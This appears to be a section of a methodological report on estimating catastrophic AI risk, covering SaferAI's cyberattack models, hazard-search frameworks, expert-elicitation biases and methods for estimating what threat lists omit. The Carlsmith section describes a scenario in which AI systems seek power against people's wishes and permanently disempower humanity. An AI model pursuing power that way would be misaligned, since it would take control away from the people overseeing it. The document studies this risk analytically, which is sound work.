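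Analysts can't screen or bound a phenomenon that nobody has recognized, so the guidance relies on monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The NRC also expects risk calculations to support defense in depth, its traditional policy of using several layers of protection. One such layer, a strong containment building, is useful whatever has gone wrong inside it.

AI risk analysts could treat their known omissions the same way, but bounding their probability would be harder. The earlier list of four threats left out an accidental war that begins with a faulty AI warning system. Analysts can use flight records to set an upper bound on how often aircraft hit reactors, but there is no comparable record of AI warning systems in nuclear crises.

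### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published two linked papers in December 2025. One is the method paper in which Murray and colleagues arrived at 560 combinations of attackers, targets and methods. The other, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the first paper's method to cyberattacks that cause economic damage.

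The 560 combinations (5 × 16 × 7) come from three existing classifications. The think tank RAND divides hacking operations into five levels, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The US government lists 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks distinguished seven types of attack.

For the cyber study, the researchers preferred kinds of attack that had been common in the past. They removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. They also found that some of the attack types, such as phishing, were only one step in a longer attack, and worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete ones. Nine scenarios remained:

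| Level of attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords; breaking into networks and selling the access |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage by a state |

These rules are sensible for choosing what to study. But because the researchers removed scenarios in which they expected AI to have little effect, the proportion of the nine scenarios in which AI increases the risk can't be an estimate for cyberattacks in general.

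For each scenario, the researchers calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 2% chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected damage would be $20 million a year.

To estimate the probability of success, they divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups hackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining access or stealing data. They join the steps with AND and OR gates, plus a third kind they call CHOICE, for cases in which an attacker can try only one of several options. Suppose the hacker at the electricity company could try only one route, and 60% of hackers would pick the password. The chance of getting through would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10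 = 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a hacker who can try both.

The researchers combine all this in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which other quantities each probability depends on. The network starts with an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. A computer then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the damage, which produces a distribution of damage estimates.

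The network leaves out some connections. As the method paper acknowledges, more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the number of attackers in the models doesn't depend on the chance of success. This probably makes the estimated effect of AI too small. The models also assume that defenses stay the same as AI improves, which probably makes the estimate too large.

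In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the AI systems of October 2025 than when they used no AI. Phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected damage rose further when AI was assumed to be able to solve every problem in the two tests. In some scenarios AI raised expected damage mainly by adding attacks, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more costly for victims.

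Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company, and each had to make about 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and they expected a much smaller increase in total damage.

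This may explain the odd result that AI appeared to reduce the damage in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against a large company. The estimated damage fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates for attackers without AI. This cut off the high values that had pulled up the original average, so part of the drop came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

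### The leak that SaferAI set to zero

Murray and colleagues write in a footnote to the method paper that a leak term would normally account for routes they haven't modeled. They set it to zero for simplicity, though they don't claim to have found every route.

This matters less for steps that the researchers don't break down, such as "gain access to the network", because an expert's overall judgment can allow for unlisted methods. Their rules discourage breaking steps into specific techniques when modeling the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

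A leak of zero can also distort the estimated effect of AI, in either direction. Suppose AI doubles the chances of both known routes into the electricity company's control network, to 0.40 and 0.20. With a leak of zero, the hacker's chance of getting through rises from 0.28 to 0.52, a factor of 1.9. With a leak that stays at 0.15, it rises from 0.388 to 0.592, a factor of 1.5. But AI might help hackers find routes that nobody has drawn. If the leak rises from 0.15 to 0.60, the chance of getting through rises from 0.388 to 0.808, a factor of 2.1.

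The researchers see new routes as a weakness of the whole approach. Experts told them that AI might lead to new kinds of attackers using new methods on new targets, such as an AI agent spreading AI worms among self-driving cars. The selection rules favor attacks that have happened before, so they would tend to miss such scenarios. Murray and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That is plausible for a single year, but the argument gets weaker over longer periods. The cyber study classes entirely new threats as unknown unknowns that would need a different kind of model.

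They did test whether an expert would notice mistakes. They gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting false numbers on the page is easier than finding omissions. In experiments with shortened fault trees, people have often failed to notice that whole branches were missing.

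Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, and suggest using the estimates for comparisons, such as which defenses to strengthen first. They also say that the nine scenarios don't show how total cyber risk would change. They repeatedly had to narrow the scenarios to get estimates that experts could defend, and covering much more of the risk would take many more models.

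### Applying an overall limit to a few scenarios

A regulator might still want to know whether an AI system keeps total risk below some limit. The method paper proposes checking this with a "basket" of representative scenarios. The analyst works out how each scenario relates to the broader category it represents, and uses that relationship to convert the overall limit into a limit for the scenario. The analyst then calculates how strong the safeguards must be to stay below the scenario's limit, and measures whether they are that strong.

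Suppose the limit is $10 billion a year in damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the scenarios in the basket add up to $4 billion. If they account for half of all such damage, the basket's limit is $5 billion and the AI system passes, but if they account for a quarter, the limit is $2.5 billion and it fails. The decision depends on the basket's share of total damage, which the nine models can't provide. That share may differ from coverage, which is a share of the probability. A basket of common attacks could include most incidents but little of the damage if the rare attacks outside it are much more destructive.

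Aviation regulators have done something similar. The method paper cites a US rule that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Regulators got this figure by accepting one catastrophic accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined, and assuming that about 100 different failures could cause one. If there were really 1,000, each could meet its limit and the total could still be ten times too high. Aircraft designers can at least go through a finished machine part by part to look for failures.

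The share can also change after a company acts on the results. Suppose the basket accounts for $4 billion of $8 billion in damage, and the company then adds safeguards that cut the basket's damage to $1 billion. If other attacks continue as before, the total is $5 billion, but an analyst who still assumed that the basket made up half of the damage would report $2 billion. The more closely the safeguards match the scenarios in the basket, the less the basket's damage indicates about damage from other attacks, so the analyst would have to re-estimate the share after each round of safeguards.

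### Searching more widely for hazards

SaferAI's classification starts with an attacker, so it can't generate scenarios in which nobody intends harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a search that starts with the AI system. Their taxonomy has four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access and tools, and the parts of society or nature it could damage. Assessors work through the subdivisions of each category, looking for ways that harm could begin or end there.

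The framework gives assessors several ways to find missing paths. They imagine one capability at its highest plausible level for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harm from an AI system that does something dangerous well and from one that does something useful badly, such as a faulty warning system that starts an accidental war. In more thorough assessments, they also look at pairs of features, since knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system that can act on the internet.

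They then trace each hazard in both directions, forward from the AI system with tools such as event trees and backward from the harm with tools such as fault trees. This is useful because a backward search may turn up a cause that the forward search missed. An analyst who started from "blackout" and asked what could cause one might think of the software supplier.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer a rough answer about the whole range of threats to a precise answer about a few, so assessors place each scenario in broad bands of severity and likelihood. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues consider the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The broad search could supply candidate scenarios for detailed models.

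The categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to miss something that falls between them. Because of this overlap, assessors shouldn't add up the results. The framework instead gives each group the risk level of its worst scenario. Finding another scenario can't lower that level, and counting the same danger twice doesn't raise it. But the level doesn't reflect how many dangers there are. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, have a combined chance of about 1 in 100, yet the reported level would be the same as for one of them.

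Before moving on, the assessors must also explain why they think they have examined each part of the taxonomy enough. A reviewer can then challenge the decision to stop searching, which is harder with a bare list of scenarios. But the most detailed level of the taxonomy contains only examples, so assessors have to add the hazards that matter for a particular system. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the method can't fully deal with unknown unknowns, and leave it to future studies to measure how many hazards assessors find.

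### Carlsmith's estimate for one route

The best-known multi-step estimate of catastrophic AI risk covers only one kind of threat. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered the possibility that AI systems would seek power against people's wishes and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith divided this into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

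| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
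| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power permanently | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Changes that look small at each step are enough to roughly double the product. For example, raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives about 10%.

Both figures leave out part of the total risk from AI, including engineered pandemics, wars and dictatorships that people bring about using AI systems under their control. Carlsmith's route would fall under loss of control in the earlier list of four threats, and might not cover all of that entry. For instance, a company could release a dangerous system by accident, without the strong incentives that the second step requires. The deadline also excludes anything after 2070. Someone who puts the risk of all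 AI catastrophes this century at 15% could therefore still agree with Carlsmith's 5%.

The revision also didn't make the estimate more complete. Carlsmith became more worried about the same route, and the routes outside it remained outside.

### The objection to multiplying many stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

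A single surprise doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. The problem is how the forecast combines the probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people first thought, so the estimated chance of surviving the fifth should rise. If the six probabilities rose from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would be about 14%. People may also be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, which can make a large difference over many stages. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 97% give 74%.

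Multiplication itself introduces no bias. If each conditional probability is correct, the product is correct, however many stages there are. The fallacy can also make danger look large. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is 88%. A good test is to estimate the probabilities of catastrophe and of safety separately and check that they sum to one. An analyst can also estimate the whole risk directly and compare the result with the product.

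Dividing a scenario into stages also lets people learn things they couldn't learn from a single overall probability. Two people who disagree about Carlsmith's 5% can find out whether they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems or about whether people could stop an unsafe one. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, the steps help show where attacks usually fail and where AI would help attackers most.

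Yudkowsky also argues that an event can often happen without passing through the listed stages. Better conditional probabilities improve only the estimate of the listed route, so the analyst has to draw the other routes or add a leak term for them.

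## Eliciting weights when people overlook what is not listed

For AI threats, the probability assigned to a leak term or a residual category usually has to come from experts. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. They have also found that dividing the same possibilities into different categories changes people's answers. Analysts can ask questions in ways that should reduce both effects, although there is little evidence for some of these remedies.

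### A car that fails to start

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how often each branch was the cause.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later reported the instructions and results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). A group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Under these were specific causes, such as headlights left on. A seventh branch was "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with only three of the main branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch caused, and the answers had to add up to 100. The researchers told all the students that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

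One shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students with the full tree had attributed 39.0% of delays to these three causes and 7.8% to "all other problems". On the shortened tree, "all other problems" covered both shares, so it should have received 46.8%, but it received 14.0%.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table compares each group's answer with two benchmarks. The first is the share implied by the answers of people who saw the full tree. The second is the share "all other problems" would get if people ignored the missing branches completely, which we calculate by deleting those branches from the full-tree answers and normalizing the rest.

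| Who saw the shortened tree, and what it lacked | Implied by the full tree | If people ignored the missing branches | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students; no battery, fuel system or engine | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

The first group's answers are almost exactly what deleting and normalizing would produce. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, which matches the calculation to one decimal place. These students treated the shortened tree as if its coverage were 0.86, but the full-tree answers imply that it was 0.53.

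Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In the table, the mechanics do a little better than that description suggests. They gave "all other problems" about twice what they would have given if they had ignored the missing branches. But that was still less than half of what the full tree implied, and the samples were small (only 13 mechanics saw the full tree).

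This experiment compares one group's opinions with another's, not with repair records. The results show that the groups were inconsistent, but the full tree may also have led people to exaggerate some of the problems it named.

A second study also found that people neglected missing branches, and that those given shortened trees judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. A short list of AI threats could therefore lower an expert's estimates of both the residual category and the total risk.

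### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little probability to "all other problems". They varied the credibility of the story behind the fault tree and, to isolate the effect of memory, separately observed which causes people could think of.

The memory explanation, called availability, is that people judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans judged homicides to be about as frequent as deaths from stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. The two newspapers the researchers examined had printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. A list of threats may have a similar effect because it gives the expert examples of some dangers but not others.

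Ambiguous categories could also explain a low answer for "all other problems." A student who sees no branch for the ignition system might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem, and so give a low answer without having forgotten spark plugs. Similarly, an expert might count a blackout caused by faulty AI software under "cyberattack on infrastructure" if the list has no better place for it. Clearer definitions would fix this, but would not help an expert who never thought of faulty software.

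People may also trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. This could be a particular problem when the list comes from a well-known institution.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the researcher wants can't fully explain the results. They found that people also lean toward giving each listed category an equal probability.

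### Describing a possibility in parts

Naming more of the possibilities doesn't simply correct the neglect, because it can raise their probability too far. According to the support theory of Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of the support:

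P(A, not B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an expert's support for "a catastrophic cyberattack" is 2 and their support for "no catastrophic cyberattack" is 18. The expert puts the probability at 2/20, or 10%. The analyst then asks about "a catastrophic cyberattack on the power grid, the banks, the hospitals or some other target". This is the same event, but the examples might raise its support to 3, which would raise the probability to 3/21, or about 14%. Psychologists call this unpacking. Unpacking "no catastrophic cyberattack", by listing several ways defenders could stop an attack, will tend to lower the expert's estimate.

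In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States come from natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

Experts also overlook what is not listed. For *Medicine in words and numbers*, Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) sent descriptions of patients to Dutch family doctors, and 86 replied. For three of the patients, some doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "other", while the rest gave them for the same two diagnoses, three more, and "other". The longer list raised the total probability of everything outside the original two diagnoses. With both lists, the doctors' probabilities added up to more than 100%, even though the doctors knew that each patient had only one of the illnesses.

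The doctors' probabilities could add up to more than 100%. When answers must add up to 100%, any probability that a category gains from unpacking has to come from the other categories. Fischhoff and colleagues saw this in their original study, where a branch of the car tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding detail under the branches had only a small effect.

Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts estimates of frequency less than estimates of probability. Asking "of every 100 such catastrophes, how many would be cyberattacks?" may therefore help. It won't be enough by itself, because the question about the car already had this form and people still overlooked what wasn't listed.

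### Equal shares among the categories shown

Suppose an expert has no idea which of four AI threats is most likely, and gives a biological attack, a cyberattack, loss of control and a seizure of power 25% each. The analyst then lists engineered viruses separately from other biological attacks, and the same expert gives each of the five entries 20%. The two biological entries add up to 40%, so a biological attack now seems twice as likely as a cyberattack instead of equally likely. If the four threats together have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of a biological one has risen from 2.5% to 4%, although neither the threats nor the expert's knowledge of them has changed.

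The split also affects the residual category. Equal shares put 20% on "other" when the list has four named threats, and about 17% when it has five. Coverage therefore seems to rise from 0.80 to 0.83, although the list includes no new route to catastrophe.

Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They propose that people start by giving each category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but still affected leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping people estimate probabilities.

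*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) offers a reason knowledge would help. It models people as estimating a probability from a sample of cases they remember or imagine, starting by assuming that all the categories are equally common. An expert might start as if there had been one case of each of the four threats. If the expert then recalls six incidents, four of them cyberattacks, the estimate for cyberattacks is (4 + 1)/(6 + 4), or 50%, instead of the 67% among the recalled incidents. With 60 incidents, 40 of them cyberattacks, it would be 41/64, or 64%. This is a sensible way to reason from limited evidence, but the starting point depends on how someone else divided up the list.

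The largest recent test produced mixed evidence about the strength of the effect. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) recruited 603 Americans to repeat four experiments from 2003. They asked half the participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. They asked the other half for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Their other questions varied the wording in the same way.

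| Event | Equal shares (two possibilities / several) | Median answer (two / several) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% |
| The hottest day is one of five named days | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% |
| A job candidate with a recommendation letter gets an offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% |
| A question about sport | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% |
| A question about one company in a 30-company stock index | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% |

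The answers moved in the expected direction each time, but for the stock index the difference could easily have been due to chance. The effects were generally smaller than in 2003. In the fourth experiment, people chose between a safe payment and a bet, and the wording made no clear difference. 21% took the bet under one version and 24% under the other, compared with 23% and 11% in 2003. There is therefore better evidence that categories change the probabilities people give than that they change people's decisions.

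The job question is closest to AI forecasting, because participants had some relevant information but not much. A 20-point difference in the median would matter a great deal for a threat's probability weight.

In the MIT study, equal shares over the five levels of harm would put 20% on the catastrophic level, so a bias toward equal shares would have raised the averages for nearly all of the 24 risks. The same bias may have affected the 2021 survey of AI scenarios, where each named scenario averaged close to 17%, an equal share among the survey's six entries. But unbiased respondents who disagree strongly can also produce averages close to equal shares.

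### A formula for the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the person's support for the event and an equal share. In a simple version, b is what the expert would say without the pull, n is the number of entries and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1:

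judged probability = (1 − λ) × b + λ / n

Suppose an expert has a λ of 0.4 and would give the residual category 0.30 if unbiased. With four threats and "other" on the list, the expert answers 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.26. If the analyst splits the same four threats into nine entries, the answer falls to 0.22. If the analyst asks only whether a catastrophe would come from inside or outside the list, there are two possibilities and the answer rises to 0.38.

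An analyst who has two of these answers can work backward to estimate the pull and remove it. The answers 0.26 and 0.38 differ by 0.12, and the equal shares behind them, 0.20 and 0.50, differ by 0.30. The pull is therefore 0.12/0.30, or 0.4, and removing it from either answer gives 0.30. A correction from two answers is rough, because real answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the categories. Clemen and Ulu built a correction method on their model and reported preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

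### A procedure for asking experts

These findings suggest the following order of work:

1. Define the harm and the period, and ask each expert for the total probability before showing any list.
2. Have the experts write their own scenarios, working alone.
3. Show the list with its definitions, and ask separately how likely it is that a catastrophe would come from outside it.
4. Give different experts different groupings of the same threats.
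5. Compare the answers, and return large discrepancies to the experts.
6. Keep every expert's residual when combining the numbers.

The reason to ask about the total first is that seeing a shortened tree lowered people's estimates of all starting failures in the second car study. But a question about whether a catastrophe will happen has two possible answers, which may pull estimates toward 50% and so raise them for an event that an expert considers rare. Analysts can compare the result with the answer to a question that has more outcomes, such as the MIT study's five levels of harm.

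Having experts write their own scenarios before they see the list should help to the extent that availability is the problem. An expert who has just described an accidental war is less likely to overlook it. The case for this step rests more on that explanation than on measured improvements in the weights, and the step can't remove the tendency to assign equal shares. It is still worth doing because the analyst can add the experts' scenarios to the list.

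The experience of the Dutch doctors suggests asking experts about the residual twice, once as "anything not on the list" and once as several named examples plus "anything else". The second answer will probably be higher but not necessarily more accurate, since unpacking can also push an estimate too high, so the analyst should record both. Experts can also give a range, but it will probably be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that 20% to 50% of true values fall outside the ranges that people are 98% sure contain them.

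Varying the groupings is the best-supported way to detect bias, because the experiments themselves work this way. SaferAI's human experts all worked through the same scenario, so comparing their answers couldn't show how much its structure had influenced them. But comparing separate groups requires many people. In Ding and Feldman's question about Sunday, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With that much variation and ten experts in each half of a panel, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the halves by about 10 points. In a small panel, the same experts can answer both versions, preferably some time apart so that they don't just repeat their first answer.

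Experts can then look at the discrepancies and decide which answer they stand by, though it is less clear how much this helps. The results for decision analysts suggest that general expertise in probability won't protect people from the bias, so showing experts their own conflicting numbers seems better than giving them a general warning.

The case for keeping the residuals rests on arithmetic alone. Suppose one expert gives "other" 0.10 and thinks that 60% of catastrophes from the list would be biological attacks. A second expert gives "other" 0.50 and puts the biological share at 20%. If the analyst drops the residuals and averages the shares, the result is 40%. With the residuals kept, the experts' probabilities for a biological attack, given a catastrophe, are 0.54 and 0.10, which average 0.32. The list's average coverage is 0.70, so the biological share of listed catastrophes is 0.32/0.70,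 or about 46%. Dropping the residuals therefore gives the wrong share and also loses the average residual of 0.30.

Experts may also write different lists, a problem that *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses. Suppose the first expert had divided the 0.10 into 0.05 for an accidental war and 0.05 for everything else. The second expert never mentioned such a war, so that expert's probability for it could be anywhere from zero to the full 0.50 assigned to "other". The average for an accidental war is therefore between 0.025 and 0.275. The analyst can ask the second expert about it, or leave the war in the combined residual, which is still 0.30.

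## Estimating and revising the probability outside the list

An expert's probability for "other" is a judgment about things the expert hasn't described, so analysts need ways to check it. They can study past incidents, compare lists by different people, or compare a list's total with a forecast of the whole risk. All three methods rest on strong assumptions, and none can measure the missing probability directly, because analysts have no AI catastrophes to count. When someone names a new scenario, analysts also have to decide which existing weights to lower to make room for it.

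### Types of incident seen only once

Suppose an analyst sorts 50 recorded AI incidents into types, and six types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a type not yet seen is then 6/50, or 0.12. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

The method works because the next incident is in much the same position as one taken out of the records. If we take out each of the 50 incidents in turn and check whether the other 49 include its type, six have no match because each was the only one of its type.

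A list of every type in the records therefore covers about 0.88 of incidents. The estimate is rough. If four of the types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of zero to about 0.26 for the share of incidents belonging to unseen types.

The method assumes that the incidents are independent. Suppose ten of the 50 were attacks by one criminal group using a method nobody else has tried. If the analyst counts them as one incident, there are 41 incidents and seven types seen once, and the estimate rises to 7/41, or 0.17. The method also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture of types as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when new AI systems keep making new kinds of incident possible.

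The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. It is 50 out of 50, or 1, if every incident counts as its own type, and zero if the only types are "accident" and "misuse". The types should therefore be as broad as the entries on the threat list.

Applying the result to catastrophes requires assuming that they happen through the same routes as ordinary incidents and in similar proportions. Online fraud could account for a large share of incidents and almost none of the catastrophic risk, while engineered pandemics could do the reverse. So although the 0.12 is good evidence about the next incident, it is weak evidence about the first catastrophe.

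### The overlap between two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works for lists. Suppose one team writes 20 threat scenarios, another team writes 16, and 10 scenarios appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it found half of all the scenarios there are, the total is twice 16:

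20 × 16 / 10 = 32

The two lists contain 26 different scenarios (20 + 16 − 10), so about six are missing.

This figure is the number of missing scenarios, not their probability. The six might all be rare accidents, or they might include the most likely route to catastrophe.

The estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose they have read the same books, and 14 scenarios appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 23, and the lists together contain 22, so only one scenario seems to be missing. Two AI models trained on similar text could agree for the same reason. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people tend to write scenarios resembling those they already know, and to favor risks that their own community understands. Some scenarios are also easier to think of than others, which increases the overlap even if the teams have nothing in common.

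The estimate can instead be too high if the teams specialize. A team of biologists and a team of computer scientists might have only four scenarios in common, which would imply a total of 80. But a scenario that neither team could have imagined does not affect the overlap. Capture–recapture is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than that it is nearly complete.

### Testing old lists against later events

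A more direct test is to count how many later events fit an entry on an old list. If 40 serious AI incidents happened after the list appeared and 30 of them fit, its coverage of those incidents was 0.75, with a 95% range of about 0.59 to 0.87.

The result depends on how broadly the analyst reads the entries, as with the Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island. Analysts can limit this freedom by deciding what counts as a serious incident before they look at the records, and by asking people who didn't write the list to do the matching. They can also publish two results, such as 30 matches under a broad reading and 18 under a strict one. Adding up the damage also helps, since the ten incidents outside the list might have caused most of it.

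Very serious accidents are usually too rare to estimate a list's coverage precisely. If a list contained all three of the major accidents that followed it, its coverage could still be as low as 0.37, because a list with that coverage would contain all three about 5% of the time. An old list's success is also weak evidence about a new technology. Even a perfect record for the five scenarios in the 2021 survey wouldn't show that they cover the risks of later AI systems.

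Analysts may soon have more data on events between ordinary incidents and global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035.

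The forecasters most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next. The earlier list of four threats includes cyberattacks on infrastructure but not errors in it. If such errors cause the first few events, that will be evidence that the list has a serious gap, at least for harms of this size.

### Comparing the list with a forecast of the total

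Analysts can also estimate coverage by adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios and dividing the sum by a direct forecast of the total risk. If the four threats' probabilities add up to 10% and forecasters put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 12.5%, the implied coverage is 0.8.

The direct forecasts with the clearest definitions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in the survey above, and its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO in September. AIRO is a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, and its headline number is their median forecast.

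| Chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, expert panel | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| From any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Suppose a study of mutually exclusive scenarios uses exactly the same definition and gives them a total probability of 1.5% by 2050. Its implied coverage is 0.75 if we divide by the experts' 2%, but 0.25 if we divide by AIRO's 6%. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 also range from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the implied coverage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

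Including other forecasters would widen the range further. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That is higher than the panel's or AIRO's figure for a much less extreme event over a longer period. The date of a forecast also matters. AIRO's figure for 2050 was 6% at the launch, but a month later, in October, Harford gave it as less than 5%.

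### Checking that the definitions match

The ratio is meaningless if the two numbers describe different events. In the MIT study, experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. Dividing 21.5% by AIRO's 0.47% for 2030 gives an implied coverage of about 46, but coverage can't exceed 1.

The numbers don't conflict, because Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, while 10% of the world's population is over 800 million people. News coverage can easily blur this difference. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a report on the MIT study, also mentions a forecast of about 3% for a third kind of event, human extinction from AI this century.

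AIRO also has forecasts for smaller harms, but its thresholds weigh money and lives differently from those in the MIT study. One AIRO level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, while the MIT study's thresholds for a catastrophe are 1 million deaths or $100 billion. A blackout that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic in the MIT study but fall below this AIRO level.

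A threshold based on deaths can also leave out a seizure of power, as in the essay that used Metaculus forecasts. AIRO has a separate forecast for AI-enabled human disempowerment, but this overlaps with the forecast for mass deaths, so an analyst can't simply add the two.

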